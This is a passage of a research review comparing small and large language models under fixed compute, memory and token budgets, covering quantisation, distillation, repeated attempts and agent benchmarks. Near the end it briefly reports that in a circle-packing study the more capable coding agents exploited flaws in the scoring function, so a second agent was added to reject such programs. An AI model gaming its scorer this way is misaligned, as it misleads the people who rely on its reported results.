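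The largest gains, of up to 60 percentage points when few resources are used, come from an idealised method that always picks the most relevant tokens and doesn't count the resources needed to find them. The experiments also used the best settings for each problem, which a user couldn't know in advance. A practical version, which selects whole blocks of tokens, still gained 45 points when few resources were used, and it matched ordinary attention with 8.6 times fewer resources.

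### A fixed amount of memory

A person with one machine may care more about what fits in its memory than about how often it reads that memory. Kim and colleagues fixed the total memory for weights and cache and asked how best to divide it. They tested more than 1,700 combinations of model size, reasoning length (from 2,000 to 30,000 tokens), number of attempts in a majority vote, and weight precision. Storing weights in fewer bits, called quantisation, saves memory but can reduce accuracy.

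They found that the best division changes when the weights take up about 4.2 GB, the size of a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Below that, it is better to spend memory on more parameters or higher precision. Above it, longer reasoning is better until accuracy levels off. Two comparisons on LiveCodeBench, each at nearly equal memory, show the reversal:

| Total memory | More memory for weights | More memory for reasoning |
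|---|---|---|
| About 6.2 GB | 4B at 8 bits, 14,000 tokens: 61.7% | 1.7B at 16 bits, 22,000 tokens: 42.5% |
| About 10.5 GB | 14B at 4 bits, 6,000 tokens: 26.8% | 4B at 16 bits, 22,000 tokens: 65.0% |

The second row shows that using the largest model that fits in memory can be a mistake if it leaves too little room for the model's reasoning. It doesn't show that a 4-billion-parameter model is generally better than one of 14 billion, because the larger model here has low-precision weights and a limit of 6,000 tokens, which may cut off its reasoning before it has solved the problem.

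Voting over several attempts was also worthwhile only above the threshold, because each attempt needs its own cache. Groups of four to seven attempts worked best with 16 to 29 GB of memory, and larger groups worked best with more. Adding a 7-billion-parameter process reward model took another 13 GB and improved accuracy too little to be worthwhile.

Two other families of reasoning models showed a similar reversal, though not at exactly the same size. On MATH-500, which is easier, the threshold dropped to roughly a 1.7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. The 2026 evidence therefore supports a threshold, but not specifically one at 14 billion parameters. Part of the difference comes from what the two studies count. Sadhukhan and colleagues count every read of the cache, so doubling the output roughly quadruples the total. Kim and colleagues count the space that the finished cache takes up,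 which only doubles. Long reasoning adds less to the total under the second measure, and a smaller model can make good use of it.

### Quantisation

Quantising the weights saves the larger model more memory, because weights make up more of its total. At 16 bits and 30,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B needs 5.9 times as much memory as Qwen3-4B. With 4-bit weights for both, it needs 3.8 times as much.

Whether compressing a large model is worthwhile depends on the task. On AIME25, Kim and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits did worse than the 14-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, even though it used more memory. Higher precision was also better for code. On GPQA, which requires more knowledge, 4-bit weights were usually the best use of memory, so a large compressed model was a good choice.

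Repeated attempts can recover some of the accuracy lost to compression. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model compressed to one bit per weight on four sets of programming problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell by 2 to 8 percentage points, but two to four attempts, checked with tests, were enough to match one attempt by the original. For someone whose hardware has little memory, a large model compressed this far is an alternative to a small one. On a B200 GPU, however, the compressed model with its extra attempts was slower than the original on three of the four sets.

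### Parallel attempts when one person has the chip

Galanti and colleagues also make the strongest case for small models. A chip serving one person has spare arithmetic capacity, and several attempts at the same question can share each read of the weights. They compared eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter one. The system ran the visible tests on each program and, among those that passed, chose the one with the highest average probability per token under the model that wrote it. The chosen program counted as correct if it passed a separate set of tests.

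| Problem set | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt | Speed of 7B relative to 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0× |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2× |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9× |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3× |

If all the attempts are equally long, the small model does about 1.75 times as much arithmetic, measured in FLOP, as the large one. But it finished sooner on every set, used less energy, and had a peak memory use of 22 GB, compared with 73 GB for the large model.

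This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that parallel attempts are wasteful for small models. Their attempts were long chains of reasoning chosen by majority vote, whereas these were single programs that each added little cache and could be tested. The advantage also depends on good tests. When a 4-bit version of the small model had to write its own tests, it scored 1 to 4 points below the large model with eight attempts. On LiveCodeBench, it failed to solve 57% of the problems even once in 500 attempts.

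The B200 is a data-centre chip, so the team also ran tests on two Apple computers with 64 GB of memory. All three authors list Apple, which sells this kind of machine, as an affiliation. The 7-billion-parameter model needed at most four attempts to match a single attempt by a 14-billion-parameter model, and it was faster on both computers. A 3-billion-parameter model needed 16 attempts on LiveCodeBench, which made it slower and less energy-efficient than the larger model. With four attempts, the one-bit 27-billion-parameter model was slower than a single attempt by the original version on the M3 Max, but about 1.6 times faster on the newer M5 Pro.

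Phones also have spare capacity for search. Hao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, studied a Qualcomm processor that multiplies blocks of 32 rows at a time. Generating a token for one attempt fills only one row, so parallel attempts can use the other 31. The researchers report that small models with search could match or beat larger ones without it.

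### Waiting time

A batch of parallel attempts takes at least as long as its slowest attempt. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) measures this delay by the number of tokens on the longest thread. Revisions and longer chains add to the delay. In measurements by Kim and colleagues on an Nvidia A100, output length affected the delay more than anything else. A 14-billion-parameter model took 138 seconds to write 6,000 tokens at 16-bit precision, and 130 seconds to write 10,000 tokens at 4-bit precision.

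Larger models may not have the advantage of needing fewer tokens to reach an answer. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with up to 70 billion parameters. The larger ones solved harder problems, but there was little evidence that they used fewer tokens on the problems they solved. For a single user, a small model that can solve the problem will therefore usually answer sooner, because the chip reads fewer weights for each token.

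### The same two models in a data centre and on one machine

The table compares Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B again, both at 16 bits. It shows how much the small model can do with the resources the large one uses for one 30,000-token answer. The calculations use the same published figures and ignore any limit on the length of text a model can handle.

| What limits the user | Parallel attempts of 30,000 tokens | Or one chain of |
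|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic alone | 8 | 240,000 tokens |
| Arithmetic and cache reads, in a large shared batch | 1.9 | 41,000 tokens |
| All memory reads, with one user | 27 | 120,000 tokens |
| Space in memory | 14 | 440,000 tokens |

In a busy data centre, extra attempts compete with other people's requests, and there is barely room for the small model to make a second one. Very small models gain little even in throughput. Kim and colleagues could serve 2.9 requests a second with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 2.64 with the 1.7-billion-parameter version, which has a cache of the same size. When 16 generations shared the weights, the smallest model was not the best choice at any amount of memory.

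With one user, the chip has to read the large model's weights for a single answer, and in that time the small model can in theory make 27 attempts. Real systems slow down at fewer attempts. In Galanti and colleagues' tests on MBPP+, eight attempts took 1.73 times as long as one, although a simple calculation from the chip's specifications predicts almost no slowdown. Sadhukhan and colleagues warn that their preference for larger models may not hold on local machines, where reading the weights can take up most of the time.

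The figure of 27 attempts also depends on the large model answering only once. Once the chip is reading the large model's weights, further attempts by that model add little time. If it makes eight, the small model can make 40 in the same time, so its advantage falls from 27 attempts for each of the large model's to five. Each further attempt by the large model gives the small model time for only 1.8 more. Someone whose machine can hold the large model therefore has much less reason to choose the small one for problems that need many attempts.

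## Small reasoning models and comparisons across released models

In most of the experiments so far, a system collects separate attempts from a model and picks one. A reasoning model does part of this search within a single answer, by trying an approach, checking the result and going back if something looks wrong. Extra inference compute helped language models much less until late 2024. Goemans and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with the improvement. Small models have since gained a great deal from long reasoning, usually with help from a larger model.

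### Training a model to use more tokens

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes the basic training method. The model writes 16 answers to each training question, and a program rewards answers with the right final result and format. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four of the 16 answers are correct and the format is always right, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, so a very weak model is hard to improve this way.

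The reward didn't depend on length, but the answers grew longer throughout training. An early version of DeepSeek-R1, trained only by reinforcement learning, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. On 366 problems from other 2024 competitions, the finished DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used about 11,400 tokens, more than DeepSeek-R1, and barely improved on a single answer. A model can build on its earlier work and correct its mistakes within one long chain of reasoning, but not across separate attempts.

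This kind of training also raises the compute used for each answer. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports that 30 training steps raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-14B on four sets of competition problems from 21% to 66%. The average answer grew from 3,548 to 15,877 tokens, so each answer took about 4.5 times as much compute. Another 20 steps added 4,000 tokens to the average answer without improving accuracy. The tests ran with the model's built-in thinking mode turned off, so some of the gain may come from recovering long reasoning the model could already do.

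### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek first tried pure reinforcement learning on two models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME, while models with at least 32 billion parameters did. Small size didn't always prevent gains, though. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 training updates, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version.

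Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, worked much better. The team fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1. They trained each model on the samples two or three times and used no reinforcement learning. The team also trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, which allows a comparison at the same size.

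| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote over 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 60.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

One answer from the distilled model beat a vote over 64 answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation probably also used less compute. The reinforcement learning run generated 512 answers per step, or more than 5 million in total. If these answers were as long as the 800,000 samples used for distillation, generating them and training on them took roughly three to four times the compute of fine-tuning on the samples. The comparison covers only one run of each kind, both using DeepSeek's own methods, so a better reinforcement learning method could narrow the gap.

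The distilled models allow a comparison between sizes, since they were all trained on the same samples. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.5% of problems with one answer each, and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6%. With a majority vote over 64 answers, both reached 83.3%. The smaller model used less than a quarter of the compute if the answers were of similar length, and no verifier added to the total. This result favours small models more clearly than most of the earlier mathematics experiments. But the test has only 30 problems, of which each model solved 25, and the smaller model started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics while the larger one started from the general version. On GPQA, where each model gave one answer per question, the larger model scored 62% and the smaller one 49%.

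### Whether the teacher's training counts

Distillation itself takes little compute. If the 800,000 samples averaged 8,800 tokens, the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on competition problems, the teacher generated about 7 billion tokens. Generating them with 37 billion active parameters took roughly 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or more if the team discarded many samples. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on the samples three times took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. A teacher on the scale of Llama-3.1-405B takes 3.65 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, several thousand times as much as both steps together. Whether the student counts as low-compute therefore depends almost entirely on whether its total includes the teacher's training.

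One way to count compute for a distilled model is to leave out what was used to train its teacher. DeepSeek built its large model to serve users, and that model would exist even if nobody had distilled it. Someone who wants a good small model spends compute only on the samples and the fine-tuning, whether or not the teacher's developer approves. If the distilled model is available to download, they don't need to spend even that. This is the right count for estimating how many people can have a capability once it exists.

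The other answer is to include the teacher's training compute, because the student's ability depended on a much larger model. Qwen2.5-32B reached 73% with the teacher but only 47% without it. If a developer trains a large model mainly to produce small ones, the comparison should divide the large model's training compute among all of them. Small models would also be worse if nobody trained large ones. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond existing abilities may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A distilled model is therefore poor evidence that small models could have reached the same level on their own, however cheaply they can spread that ability afterwards.

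### The strongest small models of 2026

In June 2026, the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released a model that makes both sides of this argument more pressing. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for coding. They used stronger, unnamed teacher models to write several solutions to each training problem, and they trained the small model on those that passed the checks. A second round used only hard problems with at least 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

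The team then applied reinforcement learning in mathematics, code and science, giving most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time. In a later stage for mathematics, they gave shorter correct answers a slightly higher reward than longer ones. Reinforcement learning can therefore be useful even at this size if the model has first learned from a teacher.

The table gives results for single answers, averaged over repeated runs for VibeThinker. OJBench is a set of competitive programming problems.

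| Model | Total parameters | AIME26 | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3% | 80.2% | 38.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0% | 62.0% | 23.5% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 93.2% | 81.9% | 41.5% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2% | 80.8% | 48.4% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 95.8% | 85.5% | 55.0% | 86.0% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning with checkable answers relies on reusable operations, such as search and error correction, which fit into few parameters, while broad knowledge needs many parameters because it consists of many separate facts. This is consistent with the close match in mathematics and the gap on GPQA.

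Two results in the table fit less well. Qwen3.5-4B is nearly as small as VibeThinker but scores 6 points higher on GPQA, so part of VibeThinker's weakness there must come from its training. GLM-5 leads by 16 points on OJBench, where success should depend mostly on reasoning because programs either pass the tests or fail. A small model may match large ones on AIME partly because all of them score close to the maximum.

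A test on new problems makes it less likely that VibeThinker had simply memorised answers. The test used 32 problems from contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026 on LeetCode, a programming website. VibeThinker made four attempts at each problem, and 123 of its 128 attempts passed all the hidden tests, compared with 111 for Claude Opus 4.6 and all 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The problems were self-contained programming puzzles. Several models scored above 95%, so the test can't distinguish well among the strongest ones.

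VibeThinker also has a search procedure in which it writes 32 solutions, extracts five important claims from each, and tries to verify or refute them itself. Each solution's weight in the final vote is the share of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power, so a solution with one claim that fails counts about a third as much as one with none. The search raised the AIME26 score from 94.3% to 97.1% and the GPQA score from 70.2% to 72.9%. Checking its own claims helped little on GPQA, where the model probably lacked the facts.

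In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka suggests keeping these scores separate from single-answer scores. He also notes that the scores for rival models come from published reports and leaderboards, which may have used different test conditions.

### Recursive self-aggregation

Longer reasoning and repeated attempts can also work together. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) have a model write 16 solutions to a problem. The system then draws four of them at random, shows them to the model and asks for an improved solution. It does this 16 times to produce a new set of 16, and repeats until it has produced ten sets. It picks the final answer at random from the last set.

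The method needs no verifier. It can use a correct step from a solution with the wrong answer, which a majority vote would discard. The team tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, and compared it with a majority vote over the same number of answers.

| Task | One answer | Majority vote | Self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 43.9% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| HMMT25, a harder mathematics competition | 27.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
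| LiveCodeBench v6 | 49.6% | – | 56.7% |
| Reasoning Gym, games | 53.9% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| Reasoning Gym, cognition and visual puzzles | 42.3% | 46.1% | 52.0% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level knowledge | 41.9% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

With this method, the small model matched and sometimes beat DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini (high), an OpenAI reasoning model at its highest effort setting. The method's gain was smallest on SuperGPQA, the test of factual recall, where a plain vote did slightly better.

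The search can't go far beyond the solutions it starts with. Venkatraman and colleagues found that average accuracy rises towards a ceiling set by coverage, the share of problems for which the current set contains at least one correct solution. Starting with more solutions raises this ceiling, but accuracy takes more rounds to reach it. On LiveCodeBench, the ceiling fell by 6 to 8 points over the rounds because the process lost some correct programs.

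Ten sets of 16 solutions make 160 answers per problem. At 8,192 tokens or fewer each, the model writes up to 1.3 million tokens. It also reads four earlier solutions before writing each new one, which can add 4.7 million tokens. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so self-aggregation can use 4.6 times as much compute as the majority vote in the table, although both produce 160 answers. The difference in time is smaller because the model can process many tokens at once when reading.

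The small model's search can take about 20 times as much inference compute as one DeepSeek-R1 answer of 32,768 tokens, the limit in DeepSeek's tests. The same calculation isn't possible for o3-mini because OpenAI hasn't published its size. Both larger models also ran without the method, which improves stronger models too. With the same settings, it raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 38% to 59% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles.

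Goemans and colleagues cite this result to support their view that search narrows the gap between models. That is reasonable for a user who can't get the larger model and has the compute to generate 160 long answers per problem, but the experiment doesn't compare the models at equal compute.

Standard reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily prepare a model for this kind of search. On four of five tasks, self-aggregation worked worse with the small model trained to solve problems in one attempt than with the untrained version. When the training also covered combining solutions, self-aggregation worked better than with the untrained version on four of the five. Two models with equal accuracy on single answers can therefore differ in how much they gain from search.

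### Comparing hundreds of test runs

Individual models show what is possible at one size, but not a general exchange rate between training and inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for one in published test results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has proposed international limits on training compute.

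He took scores and output token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. The main analysis covers four benchmarks: GPQA, AIME25, Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard academic questions), and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, he sorted the runs into eight bands by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each band. He also grouped the models by training compute, in bands half an order of magnitude wide.

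For models from every six-month release period, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off or fell. Newer models scored higher, and their scores usually kept rising up to a higher number of tokens. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher, so longer reasoning didn't let the less-trained models catch up fully.

The study leaves out repeated sampling with selection, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. The plateau therefore applies only to single runs of the test, and a user with good unit tests or a proof checker might go well beyond it. Different models also make up different parts of each curve. A model that uses many tokens may do so because it is bad at finding the answer, which would make extra tokens look less useful than they are. A band with more models will also tend to have a better top ten.

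By his headline figure, using one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The figure comes from the points where two curves reach 70% on GPQA. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the run, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The ratio of these token counts is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a ratio of about 25.

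A token from a smaller model also usually takes less compute, so token counts don't measure compute directly. By Villalobos and Atkinson's square-root rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute uses about a third as much compute per token. The less-trained models would then need only 4.5 times as much inference compute, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. If both groups had the same number of active parameters, the rate would stay at 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both figures are more favorable to the less-trained model than the published one, but all three depend on a single score on one benchmark. On the long-document test, models with less training compute needed about ten times as many tokens for the same score, a roughly similar ratio.

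### gpt-oss and the cost of running a large model

Ruiloba Portilla also compares two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Comparing these two removes differences in release date and probably most differences in method. Epoch AI estimates that the larger model used nine times as much training compute, 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 5.5 × 10²³. Users can set either model to reason for a shorter or longer time.

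The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but the gains from longer reasoning varied a lot between benchmarks. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer conversations that require tool use. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks, so the smaller model is probably a worse substitute for it on harder problems.

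The figure of 5.15 is rough because each slope is based on only two effort levels, low and high. When the smaller model gains very little, a change of a point or two in its score can change the ratio severalfold. The direction matters more than the size, particularly because the direction differs between benchmarks.

The larger model takes only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token as the smaller one, although the sizes in their names differ by a factor of six. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion for each token, while the larger has 117 billion and uses 5.1 billion.

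For the same compute, someone who can run both models gets only 1.4 attempts from the smaller one for each attempt by the larger, so search has almost no room to make up the difference. The smaller model's main advantage is that it needs less memory, about 11 GB with 4-bit weights compared with 59 GB for the larger. Memory use depends on the total number of experts because they all have to be available, even though each token uses few of them. An ordinary laptop may be able to run only the smaller model, but a data centre would have little reason to prefer it on hard problems.

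The same distinction changes several other comparisons. *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.7% on GPQA against 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b, despite being 13 times smaller by Buntz's count. But Qwen3.5-9B uses all of its 9.65 billion parameters for each token, nearly twice as many as gpt-oss-120b does, so it takes more compute to run if their answers are equally long.

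VibeThinker-3B uses less compute than gpt-oss-120b for a single answer, about 60% as much per token. With its 32-solution search, however, it uses about 19 times as much, not counting the compute for checking claims. With that search, it leads on AIME26 by 97.1% to 93.2%, or roughly one problem. For the same compute, gpt-oss-120b could have generated 19 answers and chosen among them by vote.

Even the number of active parameters can understate a model's compute if the model uses them more than once per token. Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, passes each token through the same layers several times. According to Xataka's *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor*, Artificial Analysis rates it level with Qwen3.8-27B, which activates five times as many parameters per token. Inkling writes 38% more tokens but uses about 2.8 times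 less compute. The active parameter and token counts alone would imply 3.6 times less, and the repeated passes probably account for the difference. Inkling has about as many total parameters as Qwen and needs similar memory, so it is small only in compute.

Token counts also vary between models. The Decoder reports in *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* that an earlier model, Inkling Small, averaged 24,000 tokens per task in tests by Artificial Analysis, while GPT-5.4 mini averaged 78,000. A fair estimate of compute needs both the compute per token and the number of tokens, and most published comparisons give neither.

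### Release dates, training recipes and leaked questions

A newer small model often beats an older large one, but part of the difference comes from what developers learned between the two releases. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, about seven months before the comparison with Qwen3.5-9B. A large model trained with the newer methods might have kept its lead. The observational study has a similar problem that favors large models. Models with the most training compute often come from the developers with the best data and the most experience, which may explain some of the advantage that the study attributes to training compute.

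The training recipe can matter more than size. VibeThinker-3B scores 94.3% on AIME26, while SmolLM3, also a 3-billion-parameter model, scores 41.0%. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that a 20-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens before its reasoning training, matched Qwen3-30B-A3B on AIME25. The Qwen model had been trained on 36 trillion tokens. Comparing models from different developers can't show how much of the difference comes from parameter count unless the training recipes are the same.

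Some recipes also work only on certain models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of training methods for reasoning, warns that some gains on Qwen models come from Qwen's original training and don't appear on Llama or OLMo, two other open families. VibeThinker and most of the distilled DeepSeek models started from Qwen. The review recommends comparisons at equal compute. It also notes that two runs of the same model on AIME can differ by as much as 15 points. Averaging 64 runs, as Xu and colleagues did for VibeThinker, removes most of this random variation, but the score still rests on only 30 problems.

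Leaks of test questions into the training data are harder to rule out. *DeepSeek-R1* describes removing any training text that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question, but says this can't catch paraphrases. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a review of 55 studies found no detection method that works reliably for every kind of leak. Distillation can also leak answers, because a teacher model trained on a test question can pass its solution on to the student. Testing on new problems, such as those from LeetCode contests, reduces this risk but doesn't remove the differences between models in date or training recipe. Models that one developer trained together give better evidence on size, but even the two gpt-oss models differ ninefold in training compute and only 1.4-fold in active parameters. Much of the larger model's advantage may therefore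 come from longer training or extra experts rather than from more compute per token.

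## Tests on software and cybersecurity tasks

Repairing real software was an early test of whether repeated attempts help outside mathematics. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, try each problem in SWE-bench Lite 250 times. In each attempt, the model searches, reads and edits files over many turns with the help of an agent program. The benchmark consists of 300 faults reported in open-source Python projects. The projects in the full benchmark average 438,000 lines of code, according to *SWE-bench* (2023).

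The model solved 15.9% of the problems when given one attempt at each, and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best system that submitted a single answer, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%.

Those 250 attempts cost about $1.80 per problem, enough for ten attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller comparison in the same paper supports the weaker model more strongly. With the same agent program, five DeepSeek attempts per problem solved 29.6% of the benchmark for $10.80 in total. One attempt per problem solved 26.7% for $51 with Claude and 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o. These prices include each developer's profit or loss, so they measure compute only roughly.

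DeepSeek's scores for several attempts also measure coverage, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests. Someone fixing a newly reported bug seldom has such tests until after the bug is fixed. Without them, much of the gain from repeated attempts can be lost. This happened on MATH, where Brown and colleagues found that selecting answers by majority vote or with trained verifiers did not keep up with coverage.

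With the same number of inference FLOPs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K, but the larger model almost always did better on the programming problems in CodeContests.

Later studies mostly use other versions of the benchmark, such as SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, and the harder SWE-Bench Pro. In *SWE-World* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. DeepSeek's model had needed 250 attempts to reach a similar rate on the Lite version. Verified and Lite may not be equally hard, and newer models' training data may have included the problems, since the bugs and their fixes are public.

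*SWE-World* also tested a trained verifier that chooses among eight attempts per problem by predicting test results without running the tests. This verifier raised the score to 68.2%, while two older verifiers choosing among the same attempts reached 59.4% and 59.6%. Even the best verifier fell short of coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Not counting the verifier, eight attempts use as much compute as one attempt of the same length by a model with 256 billion active parameters.

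Choosing the best attempt can also overstate the gain. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) studied predictive models built by coding agents running on open-weight models. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median AUC by 0.0081, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The gain shrank on data from a later year.

### Why longer tasks are harder for a small model

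An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a mistake at any step can ruin the result. Suppose a large model gets each step right 99% of the time and a small one 95%, and neither can recover from a mistake. On a 50-step task, the large model succeeds 61% of the time and the small one 8%, so the small model needs 12 attempts to match the large model's chance of success in one. On a 200-step task, their success rates fall to 13% and 0.0035%, and the small model needs about 4,100 attempts.

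Checks during the task greatly reduce the number of attempts the small model needs. If the 200-step task has four equal stages, and a test shows whether each stage worked, the small model can try each stage up to 12 times. It is then more likely to succeed than the large model is in a single attempt, and it takes no more steps than 12 full attempts would. The large model could repeat stages too, and real agents notice some of their own mistakes, so the reduction in practice is likely to be smaller than from 4,100 attempts to 12.

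The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how much it helps to split a fixed total budget into separate attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, averaging the results over six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Coverage of ten short runs |
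|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The gain is as small on FrontierMath as on SWE-Bench Pro, and in both tests the models had tools and worked over many turns. So the amount of work each attempt requires seems to matter more than whether the subject is mathematics or software. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs did better only once they had used 23 to 30 million tokens in total. A small model can't replace a large one there by making many quick attempts, because each attempt needs many tokens.

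Splitting the budget also helped newer models less, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath. But the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, and the results in the right-hand column hold only if someone can pick out the successful run.

Results from other studies differ on how to divide a budget. *Infrathon* (2026) had two frontier models speed up the software that runs AI systems. It compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs at equal GPU-hours. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On small components, the best of four short runs did slightly better on average.

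*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) found that one long session can perform worse than several shorter ones with the same total token budget. An agent improves quickly at first, but it has to keep reprocessing its growing history, which uses tokens and can make its behaviour worse. Restarting is therefore most useful when the next step doesn't depend much on what the agent has already learned.

### Cheap and expensive agents at equal cost

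Few agent studies give a small and a large model equal budgets. Developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, so comparisons mostly measure budgets in money or tokens instead of FLOP.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) tested four agent set-ups on 300 coding tasks. The most accurate solved 76.7% at $0.52 per task, and the cheapest solved 65.7% at $0.10. A user could make five attempts with the cheapest for about the price of one with the most accurate. To match its accuracy, the four extra attempts would have to solve about a third of the tasks the first one failed, and the user would need a way to recognise the successes. That seems plausible with good tests, but these scores cover only single attempts.

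*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) tested GPT-5 in three agent programs on a set of security challenges. One pass with Codex, OpenAI's program, solved 70 challenges for $27.71. Two passes with OpenCode, an open alternative, solved 67 at least once for $23.86. OpenCode stopped exploring earlier on many failed attempts. Because every run used the same model, the result concerns how long an agent keeps working rather than the size of its model.

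In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) gave agents a fixed budget of 40 million tokens to write programs that pack 26 circles into a square. The agents did better when they wrote fewer programs and thought longer about each one. The researchers tested an expensive and a cheap OpenAI coding model, but they matched the number of tokens rather than spending, so the experiment can't show which model performs better for the same money.

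These results all come from one geometry problem, which limits how far they generalise. The more capable models were also more likely to write programs that exploited flaws in the scoring function, so Ishibashi and colleagues added a second agent to reject such programs. A stronger model may therefore need a stricter verifier.

### Token budgets on cybersecurity tasks

Cybersecurity tests suit search well because success is easy to confirm. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to retrieve hidden text from a test system, and having the text proves that it succeeded.

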